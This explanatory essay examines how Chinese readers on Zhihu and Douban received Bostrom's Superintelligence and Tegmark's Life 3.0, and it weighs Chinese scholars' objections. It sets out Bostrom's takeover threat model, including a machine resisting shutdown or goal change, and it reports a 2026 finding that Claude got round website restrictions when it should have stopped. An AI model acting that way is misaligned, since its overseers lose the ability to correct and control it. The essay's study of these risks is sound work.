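# How Zhihu readers received the Chinese editions of Bostrom's Superintelligence and Tegmark's Life 3.0

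## What do the two books argue, and how did they reach Chinese readers?

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, are popular books on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) and the danger from machines more capable than people. Their Chinese titles are 超级智能 and 生命3.0. Bostrom's book did much to make the subject respectable. According to Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, public debate about what might end humanity shifted from nuclear war and ecological collapse towards AI when the book became a success.

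Two websites matter for the books' reception in China, Zhihu (知乎) and Douban (豆瓣). Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where readers' votes help determine which answers appear near the top. On Douban, readers rate books and write short comments or long reviews. Each edition of a book is scored separately. Douban's page for the business book *No Ordinary Disruption* lists a 2016 Chinese edition with 71 readers and a score of 6.7, while editions with two or three readers have no score. Users can mark a short comment as "useful" (有用), and the number of votes appears beside it. These votes don't determine the order of comments by themselves, since on Douban's page for *Automate This* some comments with one vote appear below comments with none.

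### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He worries that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduces this worry by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans dominate the planet through cleverer brains rather than stronger muscles, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. A machine that surpassed us in general intelligence could put us in their position.

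Bostrom develops his argument over most of *Superintelligence*. Its steps are easiest to follow in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that breaks the argument into linked theses.

1. A machine reaches human-level ability. Bostrom gives no date. He reads expert opinion as allowing a "fairly sizeable chance" of this by mid-century, and a smaller chance of its coming considerably sooner or much later. He also considers brain emulation, genetic enhancement of people and brain-machine interfaces as routes to superintelligence, but thinks AI the most plausible one. Its owners can copy a program, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power, none of which is easy with a brain.

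2. An intelligence explosion follows, meaning a rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines improve their own design. Bostrom expresses the speed of the rise as a fraction: optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. At first the effort comes from human developers. Beyond what he calls the crossover point it comes mainly from the system, so that each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

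3. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over all rivals large enough for it to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals are. The speed of the explosion matters a great deal here, because a fast one leaves competing projects little time to catch up.

4. Its goals are dangerous by default. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have humane aims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means: self-preservation, keeping their goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

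5. People must therefore solve the problem of control beforehand. Once a machine with the wrong goals has a decisive advantage, nobody is in a position to correct it.

The speed of a takeoff depends on the fraction in the second step. If recalcitrance stays constant and effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as quickly as effort, the two cancel and progress never accelerates. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely enough to deserve serious attention, though he does not rule out a slow one. Part of his reason is a point he takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. A machine would then pass through human-level ability quickly, and people might have little warning.

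Brundage observes that people often misunderstand the two theses in the fourth step, and the argument needs both. An agent as intelligent as Einstein could without contradiction devote its life to counting blades of grass. That goal alone would hurt no one, but it becomes dangerous if the agent is powerful and finds that more land, more energy and protection from interference would all help it count. Bostrom also attaches caveats to both claims. In KIT's version, "all" superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible, whereas Brundage reports a claim about a wide variety of agents, which is weaker and easier to defend. Reading Bostrom as a prophet of doom also ignores two qualifications in the handout itself, where existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion and the explosion is "a serious possibility".

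Bostrom describes two ways to control an AI system, limiting what it can do and shaping what it is trying to do. He thinks limits are unreliable because a superintelligence would probably see ways of acting on the world that its keepers had missed. Shaping its goals is also difficult, because goals are hard to state and the machine would do what its makers asked, not what they later wished they had asked. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, an AI told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom argues that even an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, is more dangerous than it looks, and he offers no finished solution to the problem of control.

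Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is that society should hold back technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. Brundage finds the principle hard to disagree with but thin on specifics, because Bostrom gives little guidance on which technologies to hasten or delay. Bostrom also considers an argument for starting research on machine superintelligence early, and KIT lays out its premises. The argument is that society will prepare in earnest only when a large research effort is visibly under way. An effort that starts early would take longer because the enabling technologies are less mature, so society would have more time to prepare.

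### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine programmed to get as many paperclips as possible. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) gives a plain version of the example, which can illustrate each stage of the argument.

The machine begins by collecting paperclips. It is competent enough to work out that a smarter machine would get more of them, so it improves its own algorithm, and the improved version is better at making further improvements. No human ordered this intelligence explosion, which began because greater intelligence was a means to more clips. If the process is quick and nothing restrains it, the machine surpasses the people and other systems that might have stopped it and gains the decisive advantage.

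According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, becoming more intelligent gives the machine no reason to abandon its goal, even a silly one, because he defines intelligence as how well an agent achieves its goals. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that the machine will acquire whatever helps it reach that goal. In Chen's telling, it buys paperclips, steals them, and perhaps turns the whole earth into a paperclip factory. It would also resist being switched off or given a better goal, because either would mean collecting fewer paperclips. It would harm people without malice, because they are in the way or made of useful material.

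Whoever wrote down the goal made the mistake at the start, and Bostrom uses the example to explain why he wants the work on control done first. The example does not show that anyone would build such a machine, or that self-improvement would go as smoothly as it does in the story. Those are engineering claims that a thought experiment cannot settle.

### Tegmark's three stages of life

Tegmark starts much further back, with bacteria. In the passage that Scientific American published as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, he defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. Replication copies information, not matter. He calls that information software and the body it shapes hardware, and he sorts living things by how much of each they can design.

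Life 1.0 designs neither its hardware nor its software. A bacterium that swims towards sugar follows a rule fixed in its DNA, and only evolution, over many generations, can change the rule. Life 2.0, which includes people, evolves its hardware but designs much of its software, as when a child learns a language, a trade or tennis. Tegmark writes that a person's synapses store roughly 100 terabytes, while the DNA the person was born with holds about a gigabyte, so no baby could be born speaking perfect English. Learning is also faster than evolution. Bacteria may take generations to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but a girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once.

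Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well. No such life exists yet, but Tegmark reports that many researchers think AI may bring it about during the coming century. He admits that the borders between the stages are fuzzy, and suggests that mice might count as 1.1 and humans with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1. The scheme only classifies life and doesn't imply that the third stage would be dangerous. Bostrom presents superintelligence as a threat to the species that built it, whereas Tegmark presents Life 3.0, which he calls "the master of its own destiny", as the next stage in a series that began about four billion years ago.

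Tegmark's book introduces the danger of AI in its opening story. In the summary by a reader whose notes appeared as Alibaba Cloud's *《生命3.0》(Life 3.0)*, the Omega team creates an extremely powerful AI, Prometheus, and uses it to take control of the whole world step by step. Bostrom also describes a decisive advantage, but in this summary it belongs to a group of people. A machine that does exactly what its owners ask would solve the paperclip problem but still leave open who the owners are and what they want. Bostrom addresses this with his common good principle, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but he reaches it near the end of his book, while Tegmark raises the problem in his first pages.

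Tegmark then describes a range of possible futures without forecasting which will happen. Some are near-term, such as automated jobs, autonomous weapons and hacked systems. Others concern what follows if AI systems build better versions of themselves until they surpass us. The far-future chapters help explain why the Publishers Weekly reviewer found *Life 3.0* both "exhilarating" and "demoralizing". In them, machine civilisations may span galaxies, and a takeover might set off an explosion of "awe-inspiring" life even if humans do not survive it. Whether that would be a disaster or a succession depends partly on whether the machines are conscious, a question Tegmark discusses separately.

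### Two books for different readers

The two books overlap considerably. Bostrom and Tegmark both take self-improving machines seriously, and both want work on safety to begin well before such machines exist. The books differ in style and in how much they demand of the reader. Bostrom writes as an analytic philosopher, coining terms, listing options and finding the flaw in each. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, says his "erudition bursts from every page", and Brundage calls the closing chapters lucid but fairly abstract. Tegmark wrote for people who have never thought about the subject. His publisher, Penguin Random House, quotes a notice from *Science* that calls his book highly readable and recommends *Superintelligence* to those who want more detailed analysis. It also quotes Bostrom's praise for the book's "unintimidating manner". Publishers select for praise,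 but these remarks also describe the book, and they agree with reviews that the publisher did not select.

The conclusions differ in the same way. Bostrom ends with a duty, the "essential task of our age", which falls mainly on researchers and the few people who can influence them, while Tegmark ends by inviting readers to think about the future they would like rather than the one that frightens them. Smolin quotes this appeal in *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity*, where Tegmark presents it as the only way to find goals worth working for together. Readers can dispute a specific step in Bostrom's argument more easily than they can disagree with Tegmark's invitation.

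### The books in Chinese

The publisher, translator, date, subtitle and endorsements of the two mainland editions remain unconfirmed, but a market for such books already existed by May 2016. Yang (2016) reported in *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* that China Citic Press had just published a translation of a book by the London robotics professor Murray Shanahan, and that China's technology industry was hotly discussing the singularity, the point at which technological change becomes so fast that human life is transformed. Earlier that year AlphaGo, a Google program, had beaten human players at Go.

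*Superintelligence* also has an edition in traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, under a different title. A Hong Kong librarian's note, Reading is Joyful's *超智慧* (2025), lists the name 唐澄暐 beside Bostrom's and recommends the summary tables and checklists as a reading aid. A bookseller's listing for the English reprint, *Superintelligence* (2016), gives the traditional-character edition's subtitle as AI風險的最佳解答, roughly "the best answer to AI risk". Bostrom promises much less, since his own subtitle offers strategies and he leaves the control problem open.

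Tegmark came to China in September 2018 for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and on 19 September he visited Cheetah Mobile, a security-software company that had moved into robots. Pandaily's *AI Dialogue between CEO of Cheetah Mobile and MIT professor Max Tegmark* reports that the company's chief executive, Fu Sheng, had read the Chinese version of *Life 3.0* before its publication in China, and said it had made him feel like a speck of dust in the universe. Tegmark said a robot might harm people because it malfunctioned, was hacked or was deliberately designed as a weapon. The report closes by advising robot makers to always fit a button that shuts the machine down. This is sensible for a reception robot, but it would not be enough for the machine in Bostrom's book, which has a reason to keep anyone from pressing the button.

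Some Chinese readers read *Life 3.0* in English, either before a translation came out or instead of using one. The notes on Alibaba Cloud quote Tegmark's definitions in English under Chinese chapter headings. A long Chinese review on Douban's page for the English paperback, Tegmark (2018), calls *Life 3.0* a new book that came out in August "this year", so the review was written in 2017, a year before Tegmark's visit to Cheetah Mobile.

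## What is known of the talk about AI danger on Zhihu?

Most of the evidence on how Zhihu users discussed AI in these years comes from one study, Mao and Shi-Kupfer's *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (2021). They read and classified several hundred posts from Zhihu and from WeChat, a messaging app whose "public accounts" publish articles to subscribers, to learn who was discussing the ethics of AI in China and what worried them. They did not study the readers of any book.

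### How Mao and Shi-Kupfer chose the posts

They searched for "AI Ethics" and "AI Morality" and took results posted up to 31 December 2020. The earliest Zhihu result dates from 28 November 2014. They used the search engine Sogou for WeChat, and first Baidu and later also Sogou for Zhihu. They collected 1,173 WeChat articles and 1,123 Zhihu threads, each thread with one question and three answers.

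They then cut both collections heavily. From WeChat they removed duplicates, promotions for books and events, audio and video items, and plain news reports, which left 395 articles. From Zhihu they removed duplicates, threads with fewer than three answers, single-sentence questions, and answers that were very short or off-topic. That left 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts.

These rules favour long answers under busy questions. The search phrases matter even more, because a user could write pages about whether machines will overtake people without using the words "ethics" or "morality". Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched from a new Sogou account and without logging in to Zhihu to avoid personalised results, but they acknowledge that they could not check how the search engines selected results. They describe censorship and covert efforts to guide opinion as ordinary features of Chinese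 social media. Because a search finds only posts that are still online, nobody can tell from this sample whether deleted posts expressed more alarm than the rest.

The two researchers classified the posts by hand. They recorded the type of author, any foreign sources, the field of application, whether the author saw risk or opportunity, and up to three reasons and three recommendations. They labeled a post "neutral" if it mentioned both risks and opportunities. They first coded the same 20 random items from each platform and settled their differences, but they do not report how often they had agreed.

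### Who was writing

The general public wrote 65.3% of the Zhihu posts. People and companies in industry wrote 16.1%, academics 14%, media accounts 3.2%, and authors with government ties 0.8%. On WeChat, by contrast, researchers wrote 47.1% of the articles and the general public 6.3%.

"General public" is a loose label here because it includes anonymous and unverified authors and anyone whose profile gave no useful information. A machine-learning engineer who didn't mention the job would therefore count. Zhihu's users were also unrepresentative of China's population. The user analyses that Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite describe them as mostly technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people, with more men than women.

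People who answer questions about the threat from AI are a further selection from that group, because they have chosen the subject. Readers who never post may give it much less thought. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite Chinese students, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) came last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, though a student who ranked it last could still have plenty to write about it.

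### Risks, hopes and a figure that does not fit

On Zhihu, 38.7% of posts stressed the risks of AI, compared with 27.1% on WeChat. Positive posts made up 19.4% on Zhihu and 7.1% on WeChat, neutral posts 35.5% and 37.7%, and posts with no assessment 6.5% and 28.1%. Much of the gap in posts stressing risk comes from academic articles on WeChat that analysed a philosophical question without judging AI. Excluding posts with no assessment, about 41% of posts on Zhihu and 38% on WeChat stressed risk, while about 21% and 10% were positive. Hopeful Zhihu users expected higher productivity and less tedious work, or thought that machines would take over repetitive tasks and leave creative and emotional ones to people.

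Mao and Shi-Kupfer give these shares for the different kinds of concern:

| Concern | Zhihu | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 11.7% | 8% |
| Inequality and the digital divide | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Human autonomy | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Humanity | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| Bias and discrimination | 4.7% | 16.1% |
| Responsibility | 4.1% | 18.1% |
| Privacy | 2.9% | 16.5% |
| Systems nobody can interpret | 2.3% | 5.6% |

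The Zhihu column is wrong or incomplete. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call employment the second most frequent concern on Zhihu, but no other category has a higher figure. They conclude that Zhihu users particularly emphasize the future of humanity, but their figure for that concern is lower on Zhihu than on WeChat. The WeChat column adds up to 90.7%, and the Zhihu column to only 53.6%. A misprint in the figure for humanity's future would explain all of this, but that is a guess. Mao's (2022) summary of the study, also titled *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, repeats the emphasis on humanity's future without giving a number. Humanity's future was probably a leading concern on Zhihu, but its share is uncertain.

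Even a correct figure would overstate the talk about extinction, because the category covers two different worries and only the first comes close to existential risk. Some users feared that AI would surpass people and threaten the species. Others feared that it would make life less human, through isolation or through teaching and medical care without compassion.

### Superhuman AI and human survival

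Fear that AI would threaten human survival was particularly common on Zhihu before 2018, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer connect it with science fiction. Users wrote of AI turning "hostile" or "evil", or "overtaking" humans. Some expected a strong, conscious AI to manipulate people, which the study classes as a concern about autonomy. These fears differ from Bostrom's, because he argues that a machine could be dangerous without malice or consciousness.

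Other users were calmer because they thought people could control the direction of AI's development. Those who knew the technology often distinguished weak AI from strong or super AI, as Chinese researchers were doing in public. Zhu Yehua (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类* ("Will AI threaten humanity?"), a magazine article on the dispute, quotes the Tsinghua University computer scientist Deng Zhidong, who said that the recent breakthroughs were in weak AI for particular tasks and that strong AI was still a long way off. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called AI a new kind of tool. Deng's point is a good answer to anyone who expected AlphaGo's successors to take over within a few years, but it does not settle what a strong AI would do once built.

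A few users welcomed the prospect. One, answering the question "Are you afraid of artificial intelligence?" in 2014, said he was not afraid, because he thought the change was inevitable. He argued that flesh and blood were too fragile, and that a civilisation that hoped to last 100,000 years and spread across light years would most likely have to move from carbon to silicon. His argument resembles the far-future chapters of *Life 3.0*, which appeared three years later.

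### The questions and some of the answers

The study cites Zhihu threads by the date of an answer, so a question may be older than the year given for it. Two of the threads with answers from 2015 directly concern AI danger. In one, a user asks how, "from the perspective of information science", to view Stephen Hawking's claim that AI may threaten human survival. Mao and Shi-Kupfer use it as an example of the fear that AI will surpass people in intelligence and ability.

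The question in the other 2015 thread is why AI should be kind. The cited answer proposes that designers build ethics into a system from the start, using a particular society's ranking of its values. Of the answers in the study, this one comes closest to the problem of giving a machine the right goals. It assumes that the designers can write the ranking down and that the machine will apply it as they meant, and Bostrom doubts both. It also doesn't specify which society's ranking a machine used worldwide should follow.

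The study's source for the talk of hostile and evil machines is a 2017 thread on the dangers of AI for human development. Zhu reports that Elon Musk told American governors that year that AI was the greatest threat to human civilisation. The question in another thread is whether users side with Musk or with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Mao and Shi-Kupfer quote a 2020 answer to it, whose writer is sure that AI benefits humanity as a whole but doubts that it benefits every individual. Although the question invited a debate about catastrophe, the writer focuses on who gains, arguing that automation raises output while wealth collects in fewer and fewer hands.

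Work was the most discussed application of AI on Zhihu, accounting for 16.4% of posts, and Marxist theory appeared often. In a 2019 answer, one user reasoned that if machines replaced workers, people would lose the wages they use to buy goods, so capitalists would keep AI at a level "not too high or too low". The user thought that without capitalists, the means of production could pass to everyone, wage labour could end, and AI might take over management. This user saw the main danger in who owned the machines, and considered management by AI part of the hopeful outcome.

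Only about 53 of the 372 Zhihu posts (14.2%) contained a recommendation, compared with 63.5% of posts on WeChat. The most common advice, at 28.3% of recommendations, was that people should adapt and keep learning. One user suggested learning some programming and quoted Sun Tzu on knowing yourself and your enemy. Technical safeguards made up 17% of recommendations, and laws and standards 15.1%. These percentages rest on very few posts, and the most common advice probably accounts for only some 15 cases.

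Mao and Shi-Kupfer quote at most a passage or two from each thread and do not report votes. Their examples show that somebody on Zhihu held a view, and their percentages give a rough idea of how common that kind of view was, but the study does not show which answers had the most support.

### WeChat and the official line

A much larger study, *Contested Chinese dreams of AI* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022), found little alarm. It compared 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018 on WeChat and People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. The two were similar, although the researchers had assumed that WeChat would challenge the official account. Companies and government bodies dominated both, and most of the discussion was about AI's economic potential, in strongly positive terms and with little critical debate.

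The study did not cover Zhihu, and its result does not directly apply there. Individuals write most of Zhihu's answers, while institutions and professionals write much of the content on WeChat's public accounts. The similarity between WeChat articles and those in the party press therefore does not show whether Zhihu users repeated or resisted the official view.

The contrast shows how much the results depend on what each study searched for. Zeng and colleagues studied WeChat articles about AI in general and found them enthusiastic. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat for articles about AI ethics over an overlapping period and found only 7.1% mainly positive. They selected Zhihu posts the same way, so the 38.7% that stressed risk is a share of posts about ethics and morality. Zhihu's discussion of AI as a whole may well have been more positive.

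### After ChatGPT

Later research suggests that the worries became more practical. Kuang and Liu (2024), in *Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI*, used computational text analysis on Zhihu discussions of AI risk. They found two main themes, the short-term risks of ChatGPT in the spread of information and the long-term risks of AI in human society. Users treated AI as a low-harm risk that people take on voluntarily, but also felt uncertain about it. The dangers they identified were mostly to national security and their own economic position.

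Some of these concerns continue the earlier pattern. Employment already mattered before ChatGPT. Kuang and Liu describe two ways of coping. One is to educate oneself, which was also the most common advice in the older sample, and the other is a collective response centred on the development of the industry. The concern with national security looks newer, since Mao and Shi-Kupfer found almost no discussion of military AI on Zhihu. The comparison is only approximate, because one study selected posts about ethics and sorted them by hand while the other analysed talk about risk by computer. Long-term danger had not disappeared as a topic, but the label "low-harm" does not fit something that might end humanity, which suggests that most users had smaller dangers in mind.

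*Public Perception of ChatGPT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found clearly polarised attitudes in posts from six social media platforms. It sorted the posts into 14 topics in four broad groups: security and ethical risks, the economy, technical uses and social relations.

### Bostrom and Tegmark in the study

Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention *Superintelligence* in connection with WeChat, not Zhihu. They list it among the works that WeChat authors frequently cited, along with Yuval Harari's *Homo Deus* and Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*. They do not say whether those authors had read it in Chinese or English, or what they took from it. Neither Tegmark nor *Life 3.0* appears in the study.

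Zhihu users seldom cited foreign sources. The exceptions Mao and Shi-Kupfer name include a collection edited by John Brockman and Lewis Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine*. Users more often referred to science fiction such as *The Matrix*, *Upgrade* and the series *Black Mirror*, mainly when writing about AI as a threat to humanity.

This is some evidence that films shaped the talk about danger on Zhihu more than Bostrom did. It is weaker evidence that Zhihu users had not read him. Someone who had learned about the intelligence explosion from *Superintelligence*, or from a WeChat article about it, could repeat the idea without naming a source, and the study would record no reference. The search could also have missed a thread about either book if nobody in it used the words "AI ethics" or "AI morality".

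## What did Chinese readers make of the books, and do their objections hold?

It is still unknown how users of Zhihu and Douban judged the two mainland translations, including the quality of the Chinese. The few known responses from readers all concern *Life 3.0*. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of Cheetah Mobile, read it in Chinese and said it made him feel like a speck of dust. Three others responded to English editions, and a magazine columnist retold the book without naming an edition. None of the five offers a developed objection. Chinese scholars do offer developed objections to the same ideas, but they seldom discuss these two books in particular.

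### What readers kept from *Life 3.0*

On Douban's page for the 2018 English paperback of Life 3.0, a user called yu commented in English on 8 April 2019 that after three weeks all that remained was the definition of Life 1, 2 and 3 "and some wild dreams". One person marked the comment as useful. The long 2017 review on the same page is friendlier, and its writer begins by describing the book as a systematic rethinking of life, intelligence and how people should get along with AI.

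The notes on Alibaba Cloud are by a blogger called SeanCheney. A copy on Tencent Cloud, another developers' site, gives their original date as 10 November 2017, little more than two months after the book came out in English (SeanCheney, *《生命3.0》(Life 3.0)序章 Omega团队*). They are excerpts with hardly any comment beyond a remark that many of the illustrations are "too cute". SeanCheney gives the Omega story one sentence, then copies out the three stages of life and Tegmark's glossary of 26 terms. The problem of giving a machine the right goals appears only in the glossary entry for "friendly AI", defined as a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours. The notes stop at the start of the second chapter, with the definition of intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals".

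Gao Feiwen (高菲文) kept much more of Tegmark's book in a September 2019 column for SpaChina, a magazine for the spa trade. Gao explains the three stages and illustrates the third with the robot hosts of the television series *Westworld*, who can redesign their bodies as well as their minds. Gao reduces Tegmark's futures to four: humanity dies out, loses its dominant position, restricts superintelligence, or rules it. Gao also warns that if humanity agreed to stop developing superintelligence, some rich person or state would carry on in secret and might end up ruling a totalitarian world.

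Gao also reports the problem of goals accurately, dividing it into three tasks: a machine has to learn human goals, adopt them, and keep them. Since nobody agrees on humanity's final goal, Gao says, researchers should first align machines well enough for people to survive, which would give them time to work out the final goal. But the column doesn't explain why a machine with other goals would harm anyone. Without an argument like Bostrom's instrumental convergence, readers have to take it on trust that a badly aligned machine would be dangerous and not just disappointing.

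Gao also presents a forecast as a deadline, citing a 2017 survey in which most scientists expected an intelligence explosion by 2047 and concluding that people have 30 years left to think. In the ending, Gao has Tegmark bravely welcoming the age of Life 3.0, whereas Tegmark asks readers to decide what future they want. The column, written for readers in the spa trade, then uses this book about the risks of AI to introduce longevity, covering telomeres, stem cells, an anti-ageing supplement and Silicon Valley's investment in delaying death.

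### Is AI only a tool?

Yuan Wei puts this objection in Marxist terms in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, arguing that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people apply it. The mode of production, roughly who owns the means of production and who works for the owners, ultimately determines that use, in Yuan's view. A 2024 paper, *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* ("Rethinking the singularity theory of AI based on ChatGPT"), also criticizes people who expect a singularity for comparing data to experience and algorithms to consciousness. It argues that the comparison is purely formal, because it leaves out the social and historical content of human intelligence, and that it leads them to mistake automatic operation for autonomy.

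Together, these arguments are strong. A machine doesn't want anything. If it does harm, the people who built it and set it running are responsible, and talk of hostile machines helps them avoid blame.

The books' reply is that the danger does not depend on a machine wanting things as a person does. In the glossary that SeanCheney copied, Tegmark defines having a goal as showing goal-oriented behaviour, which is behaviour "more easily explained via its effect than via its cause". A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, and it is dangerous even though it has no inner life. In *Friendly AI*, an extract from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) also explains why being a tool offers less protection as machines improve. He argues that human goals will eventually prevail over those of fairly dumb machines, however much trouble the machines cause first, but that a superintelligence's goals will prevail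 over ours, because intelligence is the ability to accomplish goals and the superintelligence has more of it.

The word "tool" fits AI less well in late 2026 than it did when the books appeared. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents, working alone, had completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had done things on real websites that nobody intended, usually by getting round a restriction when it should have stopped. These systems still depend heavily on people, and at Google DeepMind about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). But calling a system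 automatic rather than autonomous is little reassurance if it can find its own way past a barrier.

Yuan's point about ownership still holds, and Tegmark would accept it, since his Omega team takes over the world with a machine that does what its owners ask. But people being responsible for a machine doesn't mean they can control it. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a related complaint in *On Popularization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks the habit of seeing AI as a tool or an everyday object keeps the Chinese public from understanding it fully. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), he adds that when people say AI plays an assisting role, they are stating how things ought to be, not how they are.

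### Are the scenarios speculation?

Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI and the 'new confirmation' of Marx's human essence"), groups the singularity and the end of humanity with mass unemployment and a "useless class", and calls all these risks counterfactual. He argues that AI can replace people's general labour but not people themselves. He expects it to end wage labour under capitalism, and thinks its benefits for human development deserve more attention than its harms.

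A critic could take the point further than Wang does. Bostrom's conclusion depends on a series of claims all being true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each of the first four steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. One claim looks especially open to doubt. In KIT's reconstruction, the argument requires a young superintelligence to have both the physical and mental means to control any resource on earth, including humans, which no experiment could have tested in 2014.

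Bostrom can accept the arithmetic, because a probability much lower than 41% would still justify work on a danger that nobody could correct afterwards. But if a small probability were enough, almost any disaster would deserve attention. The reply works only if there are reasons to think each step plausible, so the strength of the objection depends on the evidence for those steps.

There is now more of that evidence, because companies have begun trying to measure whether AI speeds up the making of better AI, the step Wang treats as counterfactual. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration of its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News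 International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither describes an intelligence explosion. Still, engineers at a large company are now reporting on a process that Wang could dismiss as counterfactual in 2022. The later steps, a decisive advantage and a catastrophe, remain untested.

Yang Qingfeng objects to the charge of speculation itself. He agrees that science fiction, excited engineers and attention-seeking media have shaped the idea of superintelligence, but thinks philosophers should treat it as something real. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), he writes that some scholars see talk of superintelligence as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. He thinks they have noticed a real harm, but that dwelling on it leads the discussion astray.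 He seems right on this limited point, since a company may exaggerate a technology to sell it and still be building it.

### Kurzweil's forecasts and Bostrom's warning

Some of the Chinese suspicion of speculation was aimed at Ray Kurzweil rather than Bostrom or Tegmark. Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects the singularity by mid-century and welcomes it. In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay on AI on his blog, Wait But Why. The second part (Wait But Why, 2015) begins with a quotation from Bostrom about an extremely difficult problem on which humanity's whole future may depend, then moves from narrow AI, which does one task, to general AI and superintelligence.

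William Wang (王威廉), an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized Urban's essay in *奇点理论* (2015) ("Singularity theory"), an article for a Chinese computing magazine. He says a translation appeared in February 2015 and spread widely on WeChat, under a title that billed it as the strongest argument yet for AI reaching the singularity. According to Wang, many readers were left wondering whether AI had advanced so far that people could only wait to die. In his subtitle he asks whether the theory is science or junk, and he objects that Urban, a politics graduate, had built on Kurzweil's "singularity theory", added scientific fantasies, and drawn charts by hand without sources or real data.

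The complaint about Urban's charts is fair, though his degree is irrelevant. Wang also traces the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. That period ended in 2023 without a superintelligence. This doesn't count against Bostrom, who gives no date and wants people to work on the problem rather than wait for the end. But Chinese readers who came across his warning in Urban's essay found it alongside Kurzweil's forecasts and could easily have rejected both. English readers also misunderstood Bostrom, and Brundage found that mischaracterisations of his ideas and those of his supporters were common despite the attention the book received.

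Kurzweil differs from the two books first on whether progress follows a predictable curve. He extends past exponential growth into the future, and intuition is a poor guide to such growth. Thirty steps that start at one metre and double in length each time would cover more than a million kilometres, well past the Moon. At a 2019 panel described in COSM's *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer or Impossible?*, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI answered that people who extrapolate exponentials "can be exponentially wrong". He added that computers retrieved words without understanding them, and that a program that had taught itself chess in four hours was built for chess.

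Etzioni's warning about curves still holds, but his examples are out of date, because AI has since produced work that can't be dismissed as retrieving words. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans describes the result in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

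Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a historical growth curve, because his intelligence explosion comes from a loop of self-improvement, which Harris's summary of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* also describes. Steady exponential growth is only one of the results his fraction allows. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before if effort grew in proportion to intelligence and each gain made the next one easier, so that recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the first doubling took a year, all the later ones would in theory fit into the following year, although physical limits would end the process sooner. A smooth trend before the loop begins is therefore weak evidence of how fast intelligence would grow afterwards.

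The second difference concerns merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father, using 50 boxes of letters, bills and other papers, DNA from the grave, and nanobots that would enter Kurzweil's brain to reconstruct his memories. Gao's column includes a similarly hopeful prediction that in 25 years nanobots a billion times more capable than today's will repair cells and let people live for centuries.

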